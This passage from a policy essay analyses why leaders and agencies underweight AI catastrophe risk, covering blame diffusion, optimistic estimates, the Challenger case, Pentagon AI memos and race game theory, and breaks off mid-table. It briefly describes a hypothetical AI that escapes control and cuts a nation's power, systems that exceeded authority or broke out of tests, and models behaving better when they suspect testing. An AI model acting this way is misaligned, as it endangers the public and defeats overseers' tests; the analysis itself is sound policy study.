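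Even assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert placed only about a tenth of this century's risk before 2030. On that forecast, today's leaders would leave most of the risk to their successors.

But a leader's decisions in the next few years may also affect how dangerous AI is decades later, for example by setting rules that other countries copy. That makes early action more valuable to the world but doesn't increase what the leader gains from it while in office.

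Some leaders don't expect to leave office soon. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, so Xi Jinping could in principle govern for decades. In the table, a leader who expected another twenty years in office would count 43 of the safeguard's 60 units, more than four times as many as a leader with a four-year term.

Such a leader would also have to be patient. The politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' experiment discounted future benefits at about 27% a year. At that rate, more than 60% of the safeguard's value to a leader who rules for twenty years would come in the first four. Voters also cannot remove a leader who doesn't face competitive elections, so a longer horizon may come with less accountability. Determining which effect is larger would require evidence about how such governments spend money on AI safety, and they publish little of it.

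### The problem of many hands

Accountability is diffuse when so many people and bodies share responsibility that nobody can make any one of them answer for a failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

People usually blame whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official separately, by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted by choice. Officials can answer the first test by claiming that their own part made no difference, and the second by claiming that they didn't know what would happen or had no real alternative.

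Suppose a defence ministry's purchasing agency buys an AI system to protect military networks. The system escapes control and shuts down the country's electricity for weeks, and thousands of people die. At least five parties could have prevented the disaster.

| Party | Contribution | Likely excuse | Weakness of the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the system | The agency used it in conditions that the developer had never tested | The developer knew the system's faults better than anyone |
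| Evaluator | Tested it and reported no serious fault | It had three weeks, and the decision to deploy belonged to others | It could have reported that three weeks were too few |
| Purchasing agency | Bought and installed it | It relied on the evaluator's report | It set the three-week deadline |
| Regulator | Raised no objection | The law gave it no power over military systems | It could have warned ministers |
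| Head of government | Demanded quick deployment to keep up with a rival | Nobody told her about the danger | She had made it clear that she didn't want delays |

Every excuse in the table is partly true. An inquiry could blame the developer for the fault, the agency for the deadline and the head of government for the pressure, and still find nobody responsible for the whole disaster.

The rules for approving a system affect which excuses work. Suppose deployment required approval from any three of the five, and all five approved. Each could correctly say that it would have gone ahead without their approval. If each of them had a veto, that excuse fails, and they would have to plead ignorance instead, probably by saying that they trusted the others' checks. Giving everyone a veto therefore makes it easier to assign responsibility afterwards, but may tempt each of them to check less carefully.

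### Who gets the blame for a delay?

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Whether this makes them careful about disasters depends on what else they could be blamed for.

Suppose testing would cut the chance of an AI failure from 2% to 1%, and taking all the blame for a failure would do 100 points of harm to an official's career. If he alone would be blamed, testing reduces the expected harm to his career by 1 point. If an inquiry would be equally likely to blame any one of five people, including him, testing reduces it by only 0.2 points. Suppose testing also causes a delay that everyone will know he ordered, which does his career 0.5 points of harm. To protect his career, he would order the tests if he alone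 would be blamed for a failure, but skip them if the blame could fall on any of the five.

Weaver listed several ways politicians avoid blame. They can keep a difficult question off the agenda, pass the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat, or act together with colleagues so that nobody can single them out. A head of government could keep the question off the agenda by never asking for an estimate of the risk, since she can't be accused of ignoring an estimate she has never seen. To an outsider, this would look the same as the inattention García Martínez found among British lawmakers, but briefing her would not help, because she would prefer not to know.

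A leader can make a country safer by letting someone else decide whether to delay an AI system. If an independent regulator has the power to halt a deployment, the head of government can tell angry ministers that the delay wasn't her choice. A politician who wants to avoid blame for delays may therefore be more willing to accept such a regulator than to order a delay herself. The regulator's staff would have good reason to be careful, because a failure would be traced to their approval. Critics of drug regulators often say this incentive makes regulators too cautious, since patients harmed by an approved drug are much easier to identify than patients who died waiting for one.

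### Why nobody notices a success

When a safeguard works, nobody can observe the disaster that would have happened without it. Healy and Malhotra suggest this is one reason preparedness wins so few votes. People who receive relief, by contrast, know roughly how much worse off they would be without it.

For a rare danger the evidence is especially thin. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that the government tested its AI system and that it didn't. With testing the chance of failure is 1%, and without it 2%. If nothing goes wrong, the probability that the government did the testing rises only to

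0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98) ≈ 50.3%

so a quiet term in office tells the voter almost nothing. If the system does fail, the probability that the government skipped the testing rises from 50% to 67%. That is stronger evidence, but a careful government will still look guilty if it is unlucky, and a careless one will escape suspicion 98% of the time.

Voters who judge by results can't reward leaders for being careful. To encourage precautions, voters would have to know about them and reward them directly, or punish failure so severely that leaders take precautions out of fear.

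### Punishment after a catastrophe

The punishment that a precaution saves a leader from is, on average,

Δp × q × D

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of failure, q is the chance that anyone would punish the leader for a failure, and D is the harm that the punishment would do.

D is limited because a leader can lose office only once. Suppose losing office counts as 1, and testing would lose the leader support worth 0.03, perhaps by delaying a popular programme, but lower the probability of failure by one percentage point. Even if voters were certain to remove her after a failure, the expected benefit of testing to her would be only 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01, a third of what she would lose by testing. The prospect of prison or disgrace would raise D, but not in proportion to the harm of a catastrophe that kills millions.

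Voters don't reliably punish leaders for poor preparation. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage had no clear effect on the vote for the president's party. Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, after Hurricane Katrina, despite more than $94.8 billion in federal relief, but these losses are weak evidence that voters punished poor preparation. News coverage had concentrated on the mishandled rescue effort, and the party had other troubles in those years. Gilens and colleagues cite better evidence that preparation can matter. After severe flooding in a large American city, residents' opposition to the mayor was linked to how well they thought the government had prepared their neighbourhoods.

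The worse the catastrophe, the smaller q is and the weaker the threat of punishment. After a failure that kills thousands, courts, journalists and voters can still hold leaders to account. After one that destroys the state, there may be no courts or elections. If everyone dies, q is zero, as in Wiener's argument about the law.

### A leader would be a victim too

Leaders have a personal reason to prevent an AI failure that would kill everyone, since they and their families would die too. They would have this reason even if no court could punish them.

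This reply is strong. Suppose the leader considers her own death, and her family's, 20 times as bad as losing office. If AI failure would kill everyone, testing that lowers its probability by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to her, nearly seven times the 0.03 she would lose politically. She should order it for purely selfish reasons. If she accepts the 2% and still refuses, her incentives don't explain the refusal well, and she is more likely giving the probability too little weight.

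The result depends on how high the risk is. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put it at 0.12%. A selfish leader who agreed with them would refuse the testing, because halving the risk would be worth only 0.012 to her, less than the testing costs.

A leader's personal reason to prevent a failure also depends on when it would happen and whom it would kill. With the constant annual risk used earlier, a leader who expects to live ten more years will be alive for about 39% of the safeguard's thirty-year benefit. That is more than the 16% that falls within one term, but most of the benefit would still come after her death. Many catastrophic failures would also spare the leader. If a failure killed ten million people in other countries, or mostly killed people too poor to protect themselves, she would have no personal reason to prevent it.

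Leaders have also accepted a serious risk of disaster to themselves when they feared the alternative more. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later reported that Kennedy had put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to die, which probably helped them reach a settlement, but it had not stopped either of them from starting the confrontation. A leader who expects a rival with superior AI to destroy her government or her country is in a similar position, because she could be a victim of either losing the race or an AI failure.

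## Why do agencies play down the dangers of their own programmes?

Even a leader with strong reasons to prevent an AI failure has to find out how likely one is. The people who know the system best usually work for its sponsoring agency, the government body that funds, promotes or runs the programme and gains from its success. Such agencies tend to produce risk estimates that are too low, even when nobody lies.

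### How an estimate becomes too favourable

Planners usually begin their estimates with the details of their own project. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school course on decision-making. Its members guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Yet the colleague had just guessed about two years for their own team, which took eight.

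Kahneman called the team's method the inside view, in which people imagine the steps ahead and add up the time each will take. The outside view starts from how comparable projects turned out. Safety staff take the inside view when they list the ways an AI system might fail and add up the probabilities. Their list omits failures that nobody has imagined, so the total will usually be too low, however carefully they estimate each item.

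Competition for money can make a funded programme's estimate too low even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose five teams propose programmes that each carry a 2% risk of failure, and each team honestly puts its risk at 1%, 2% or 3% with equal probability. If the ministry funds the team with the lowest estimate, the probability that the winner's figure is 1% is

1 − (2/3)^5 ≈ 87%

so the ministry will probably fund a programme that is twice as dangerous as its own staff believe.

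Warnings also weaken as managers pass them up. Suppose an engineer puts the risk at 2%, and each of the four managers between her and the minister lowers the figure by a third, because the engineer is known to be cautious or the last scare came to nothing. The minister is told that the risk is about 0.4%. That is well below the 1.2% at which the testing in the earlier example becomes worth its price, although no manager changed the figure by much.

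Once the system is running, every month without a failure seems to confirm the agency's low estimate of the risk. But after 100 uses without a failure, a risk of about 3% per use is still plausible, because a system with that risk would have a clean record about 5% of the time. In general, after n uses without a failure, the risk per use could plausibly be as high as about 3/n.

A clean record means even less if conditions then change. *Off Target* (2026), a paper on alignment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had looked perfectly reliable in training because running right had always led to the coin. Some models also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in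 2025, showed signs of suspecting this in more than 80% of some alignment tests, compared with under 10% for its predecessor.

### Optimism or deceit?

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, distinguishes two explanations for overly optimistic forecasts. Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to expect better results than comparable cases have produced, and people who have it believe their forecasts. In strategic misrepresentation, planners knowingly understate costs or exaggerate benefits to win approval.

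In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten had cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28% overall, 20% for roads, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 45% for rail. In a later study they found that new rail lines attracted, on average, only about half the passengers planners had predicted.

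They blamed deceit more than error. If the mistakes were honest, they argued, forecasts would be too high about as often as too low, and the errors would shrink as planners learned. But the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Martin Wachs, an American transport scholar, had more direct evidence from planners and engineers, who said their superiors had made them revise forecasts until the numbers supported the project.

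The cost data alone can't prove dishonesty, because optimism can lead sincere forecasters to err in the same direction. The funding example shows how a ministry could keep choosing underestimates from honest teams. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have also objected that many projects grow after approval, so some of the extra cost pays for additions to the original plan. Flyvbjerg later described optimism and misrepresentation as complementary explanations, with misrepresentation more important where political pressure is high.

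Records of past projects may correct an agency's sincere optimism about its programme. They can't remove the incentive to misrepresent the dangers, but they make misrepresentation easier to catch.

Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, warns against assuming that agencies always promote themselves. Agency heads don't earn more when their budgets grow, and expansion brings controversy that many would rather avoid. Some staff identify closely with their agency's mission, but others came for the pay or for public service in general. His argument concerns agencies that regulate other people, so it is less reassuring about an office that runs a programme and will lose its funding if the programme falls behind.

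### The space shuttle

NASA ran the space shuttle and also decided whether it was safe to fly. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he examined how NASA had estimated the risk.

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

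NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk is p on every flight, the probability of losing at least two in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − p)^135 − 135p(1 − p)^134

Richard Feynman reported in his appendix to the 1986 Challenger inquiry that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The Shuttle went on to complete its programme with two losses in 135 flights. If the risk was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of at least two losses was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million, so the managers' figure was almost certainly wrong.

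The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of the earliest flights as about 1 in 9. The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have ruled this out, because they are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight.

The managers had access to a better estimate. A safety officer had counted the failures in nearly 2,900 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets and found 121, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and Feynman accepted that great care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100. NASA officials responded by treating the need for safety as evidence of safety. They said that the shuttle, unlike those rockets, carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

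Feynman allowed that NASA managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep Congress funding it, or might have believed their own estimate because they barely communicated with their engineers. Flyvbjerg later separated these two explanations.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and interviews before publishing *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She concluded that most of the people involved had been sincere, and called the process that misled them the normalization of deviance.

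Challenger's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. The designers expected that hot gas would never damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They calculated that a ring could survive much worse damage and noted that a second ring lay behind it, so they classed the problem as an acceptable risk. When similar damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. After gas burned a third of the way through one ring, officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any burning, so the damage showed that something was wrong.

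On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. The seals had leaked badly on the coldest flight so far, at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. But they had also leaked on a flight in warm weather, so the engineers couldn't prove that cold was the cause. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

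Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had followed NASA's rules, not broken them to protect the schedule. NASA's procedures demanded numerical evidence before anyone could overturn an accepted risk, and the engineers did not have enough. Replacing the managers probably would not have solved the problem, because new managers with the same procedures and history would probably have launched too.

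The loss of Columbia supports her argument. A piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had come loose on 65 of the 79 earlier missions for which investigators had usable images, and NASA, by then under largely different managers, had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Each safe landing reassured the managers, as near misses had reassured people in the experiments.

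Vaughan's account allows for incentives, because pressure to keep to the schedule had shaped what NASA counted as normal. Her work explains how sincere experts can talk themselves into a dangerous decision. But we can't infer from it how often they do, because she studied a disaster, and many organisations that accept small departures from a design never suffer a disaster.

### Speed and testing at the Pentagon

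Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a memo on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). In its best-known sentence, he told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth does not define alignment in the memo. The lexicon of the department's Chief Digital and AI Office defines it as a measure of whether AI models represent human preferences or values, and does not mention control or catastrophe. The sentence in the memo might even refer to offices that have not yet coordinated their plans. Hegseth never discusses losing control of an AI system there, so it would be wrong to quote him as having weighed a catastrophic failure and accepted the risk.

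Yet one project in the memo would develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A failure of alignment there could kill people, whatever definition Hegseth had in mind. His silence about this risk looks more like inattention than a deliberate gamble, although the memo has a classified annex that may cover more.

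In the memo, Hegseth tells the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how fast seven leading projects deploy their systems and to report the results every month. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much staff use each AI system and how much it helps their missions.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the Pentagon is measuring success by speed of adoption instead of reliability. This is a little unfair, because an unreliable system should score badly on how much it helps missions. But a monthly report will show a delay at once, and won't show a rare danger until something goes wrong. An official who wants good figures therefore has a reason to cut delays.

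Hegseth also includes "test and evaluation and certification" in a list of areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and he creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He seems to consider the testing rules themselves an obstacle, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though he might mean only that the department should remove whatever delays its tests. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech that month that such barriers, including those in testing, now counted as "operational risks". The board can't waive the operational tests that federal law requires for major weapons, but many AI tools are not major weapons.

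The department has a serious case for speed. Hegseth expects AI to transform warfare within a decade, and soldiers with outdated systems may die fighting an enemy with better ones. He describes new models as more robust and more capable, so a long approval process could leave troops with a less reliable model. He also wants soldiers to try systems early, so that developers hear about faults within days.

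These arguments are strongest for faults that someone will notice and can repair, such as errors in a tool that summarises documents. They are much weaker for an agent with access to weapons or networks, because its first serious fault may be impossible to undo. Hegseth applies his comparison to both systems, though it may be right only for the first. CNAS accept the need for urgency but expect trust to become the main limit on military AI. As systems grow more capable, commanders will gain more by giving them wider access, but they will be able to do so only if they have good reason to think the systems will behave as intended. On this view, spending on alignment now would let the military move faster later.

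Pressure for speed also comes from above the department. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, which directs all national security agencies to adopt AI faster. On 27 October the department's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered a review of how to bring commercial AI onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* quotes his warning about organisations "hidebound by cumbersome processes", though he also asked for recommendations on managing AI models.

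Few staff are in a position to slow a programme down. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined cuts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025 at the office that oversees weapons testing. The office had 173 programmes to watch, and its remaining staff told the auditors that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults.

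Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) describes a second GAO report, from October. By February 2026 the Pentagon division responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities.

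That gap in meetings began more than a year before Hegseth's memo, while Joe Biden was president, so the memo can't have caused it. The work seems to lose out to more urgent business under leaders with very different views.

The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the answers suggest that staff do notice dangers, as NASA's engineers did, and that the problem may be what happens to their concerns afterwards.

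### When the law lets an agency count a risk as zero

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, notes that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed American agencies to treat a small and uncertain risk as if it did not exist. In the leading example, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assessed the environmental effects of new reactors on the assumption that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court accepted this because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, had used the assumption for a limited purpose, and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the analysis. The justices added that courts should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

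Courts have limited agencies' freedom to dismiss unlikely dangers. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the same commission's environmental reviews must consider both the probability of an accident and its consequences. The commission could ignore a harm only if it was so unlikely as to be "remote and speculative", or if the combination of probability and harm was small enough. This is close to a test of expected loss, under which a risk of AI failure as high as 1% could hardly count as negligible.

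The wording of a statute can require an agency to act on a small risk or prevent it from doing so. When Congress banned colour additives that cause cancer, it made no exception for tiny risks, so in 1987 a court stopped regulators from approving a dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 9 million. In 1980, the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency could not tighten its limit on benzene without first showing that the existing exposure posed a significant risk.

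These rules matter only once an agency has started an analysis. Livermore points out that the White House reviews costs and benefits when an agency proposes a regulation, but not when it decides to do nothing. When he wrote in 2022, no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI. Phillips-Robins found no public federal assessment of the costs and benefits of regulating misaligned general AI. A military decision to deploy an AI system isn't a regulation, so it doesn't trigger the White House review. The Pentagon rarely needs a court's permission to treat a risk as zero, because nobody has required it to quantify the risk.

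### Correcting estimates with past cases

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which turns Kahneman's outside view into a procedure. An analyst chooses a group of comparable past projects, measures how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast by the same amount. In 2004 Flyvbjerg used his data to advise Britain's Department for Transport on how much planners should add to their cost estimates.

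| Type of project | Average overrun in the 2002 study | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |

The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for unexpected costs. Analysts calculated that to be 80% sure of staying within budget, the promoters needed to add 57% to the base cost instead, for a total of about £400 million. The analysts did not have to find a mistake in the plans or accuse anyone of dishonesty to reach this figure.

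The UK Treasury has required explicit adjustments for optimism since 2003. Its guidance draws on a review of 50 large public projects by the engineering consultants Mott MacDonald. For projects that develop new equipment or software, planners should add 10% to 200% to their cost estimates and 10% to 54% to their time estimates. They start at the top of the range and may reduce the addition only as they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, whereas at Thiokol it fell on the engineers who wanted to delay the launch.

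A finance ministry could already apply these adjustments to the budget of an AI programme. They cannot be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because no advanced AI system has yet caused one, and the estimate would depend on which other technology the analyst chose for comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection. But officials can also reject a useful comparison. NASA's officials dismissed the record of 2,900 rocket launches because they considered their own rocket special, and Flyvbjerg finds that planners often exaggerate how unusual their projects are.

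AI programmes do have lesser failures on record, such as systems that exceeded their authority or broke out of a test environment. An agency could compare how often these happened with how often its staff had predicted they would. Suppose staff had forecast one such failure in every 100 tests and six occurred. If their estimate of a catastrophic failure were too low by the same factor, the 0.4% that reached the minister in the earlier example would become 2.4%, and the testing would be worth buying.

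The size of the underestimate might be quite different for catastrophes, since a system that breaks minor rules may be far from able to do catastrophic harm. But a minister who knows that an agency has underestimated small failures sixfold has good reason to distrust its figure for large ones. To discover such an underestimate, the agency would have to keep monitoring its systems after deploying them. KJZZ reports that three of the ten Pentagon officials in the GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would do this.

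## How does a race lower the value a state puts on alignment?

A state in a race may lose its lead while it does safety work. The work also gives less protection than it would without a rival, because the rival may finish first and cause the failure instead. Even an unbiased leader would take both facts into account. A leader who also underestimates the risk, or expects to bear little of the loss, may refuse measures that are worth taking even in a race.

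### A rule for adopting a safety measure

Let Δp be the amount by which a measure cuts the probability of AI failure, and L the loss that a failure would cause. The measure also causes a delay, which cuts the state's chance of winning the race by Δq. W is the stake, meaning the difference between winning and losing. Leaving aside the money it costs, the measure is worth adopting if

Δp × L > Δq × W

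Suppose the measure cuts the risk of failure by 5 percentage points, and a failure would do 300 units of harm. The delay lowers the chance of winning the race by 10 points, and winning rather than losing is worth 100 units. The expected harm avoided is 0.05 × 300 = 15 units and the expected loss from the delay is 0.10 × 100 = 10 units, so an unbiased leader adopts the measure.

Suppose another leader relies on an agency's optimistic estimate and believes the risk is half its true level. She thinks the measure removes 2.5 points of risk, which makes it worth 7.5 units. She counts only the 60% of the harm that would fall within her term, which leaves 4.5 units. Because others would share the blame, she counts only 70% of that, which leaves 3.15, and she rejects the measure. These multipliers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a national leader.

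| What the leader does | Benefit | Cost, counting all the harm from defeat | Cost, counting only harm from defeat within her term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the risk accurately and counts all the harm | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Believes in half the risk | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Also ignores harm after her term | 4.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Also expects to share the blame for a failure | 3.15 | 10 | 6 |

The last column assumes that 60% of the harm from losing the race would also fall within her term. Her short horizon then multiplies both sides of the rule by the same number:

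0.6 × Δp × L > 0.6 × Δq × W

The 0.6 cancels, so the horizon doesn't affect her decision. She still rejects the measure, because 3.15 is less than 6. But correcting her estimate of the risk could now change her mind on its own, since it would double the benefit to 6.3, just above the cost. If she also counted all the harm from defeat, the cost would be 10, well above the benefit.

A short time horizon makes a leader value alignment less only if a larger share of the harm from losing the race than of the harm from AI failure would fall within the leader's term. That may be true if the leader expects a rival to win in three years and the most dangerous systems to come later. If the winner would need decades to turn its advantage into power, a short horizon could make the leader value alignment more.

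Shared blame may weaken a leader's incentive to prevent an AI failure more than the incentive to avoid losing the race. Many parties contribute to an AI failure, but everyone may know who ordered the delay that lost the race.

### Only one of the dangers has an enemy

A rival state also makes losing the race easier to picture than an AI accident. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a halt by pointing to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

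People arguing for the race can give a minister a named competitor, a country and a sum of money, but nobody can give the same details about an accident that has not happened in a system that nobody has built. Cheney's one percent doctrine suggests that a small probability can seem to demand a response when the threat comes from a hostile group.

Suppose a leader judges the risk of failure accurately and counts all the harm, but gives the lost chance of winning twice the weight it deserves. A safety measure with a benefit of 15 units and a downside of 10 then seems to her to have a downside of 20, so she rejects it. Better evidence about alignment would not correct this, because her mistake is about the race.

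A rival's investment affects the chance of losing, so a leader who reacts to Alibaba's announcement isn't necessarily biased. She would be biased if, because the announcement came from an enemy, she gave it more weight than its effect on the race justified.

### Trading safety for speed

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to model how competitors would behave without such biases. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

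A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any of them is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

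s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With half as much enmity, the two teams would choose full safety. Trust between rivals can therefore improve safety in this model as much as any technical advance, because it reduces how much each team loses if the other wins.

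The danger increases if both teams know how capable each of them is, because the leading team can then cut its safety to just the level that keeps it ahead. With full enmity and μ = 1, its safety equals its lead, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

In the model, a state at full enmity considers a rival's victory just as bad as a disaster. L would then equal W in the adoption rule, so a one-point cut in the risk would be worth as much as a one-point rise in the chance of winning. Most people would surely prefer living under a rival's dominance to human extinction. In later models, a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat even when the winner takes everything, and self-interested states may sometimes hold back.

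### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

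Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first by 0.5 − x, but brings the cost c on itself. It does better to hold back if

c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

This is the adoption rule in different notation, where c is the expected loss that restraint avoids, 0.5 − x is the lost chance of winning, and A − B is the stake. With a stake of 100 and x = 0.4, restraint is worthwhile when c is more than 10. The measure in the worked example avoids an expected loss of 15, so a country in that position would hold back.

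If the rival accelerates instead, the country loses c whatever it does. Holding back gives it xA + (1 − x)B − c, and accelerating gives it 0.5A + 0.5B − c. Since c appears in both, it doesn't affect the choice, and accelerating is better because it offers a higher chance of being first.

When c is small, each country therefore accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is large, mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

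Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If AGI seems far off, what each country earns from ordinary AI in the meantime matters more. Suppose the advantage from accelerating exceeds c by 10 units. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as steady development earns at least 1.1 units more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, steady development must earn at least 10 units more. But a government may well expect accelerating to earn more, since it brings useful products sooner, and in that case these earnings make restraint harder.

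A simpler calculation shows how high the risk must be. In the game described by *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Suppose winning is worth W, a catastrophe costs L, and a newly built system causes one with probability q. A state that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − q)W − qL, which is negative if

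q > W / (W + L)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable when the risk of catastrophe is above 10%, and 10% was the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey. At the 0.12% that sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, restraint is stable only if a catastrophe is more than 830 times as bad as winning is good. Two governments could therefore both understand the game and still disagree about whether restraint makes sense, because they believe different forecasts.

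### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would find it in their interest to stop developing superintelligence for a time. Their answer depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
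- Technological uncertainty makes it harder to predict the winner from the capability gap.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state can either pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state wins. The 15% figure is a judgement they made after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, which covered a range of bad outcomes but not the effect of racing.

In a race where the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), two evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%. The table applies the model's equations to a state deciding whether to pause.

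| What the rival does | How much pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe | How much pausing cuts the state's chance of winning safely | Cost of catastrophe above which pausing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
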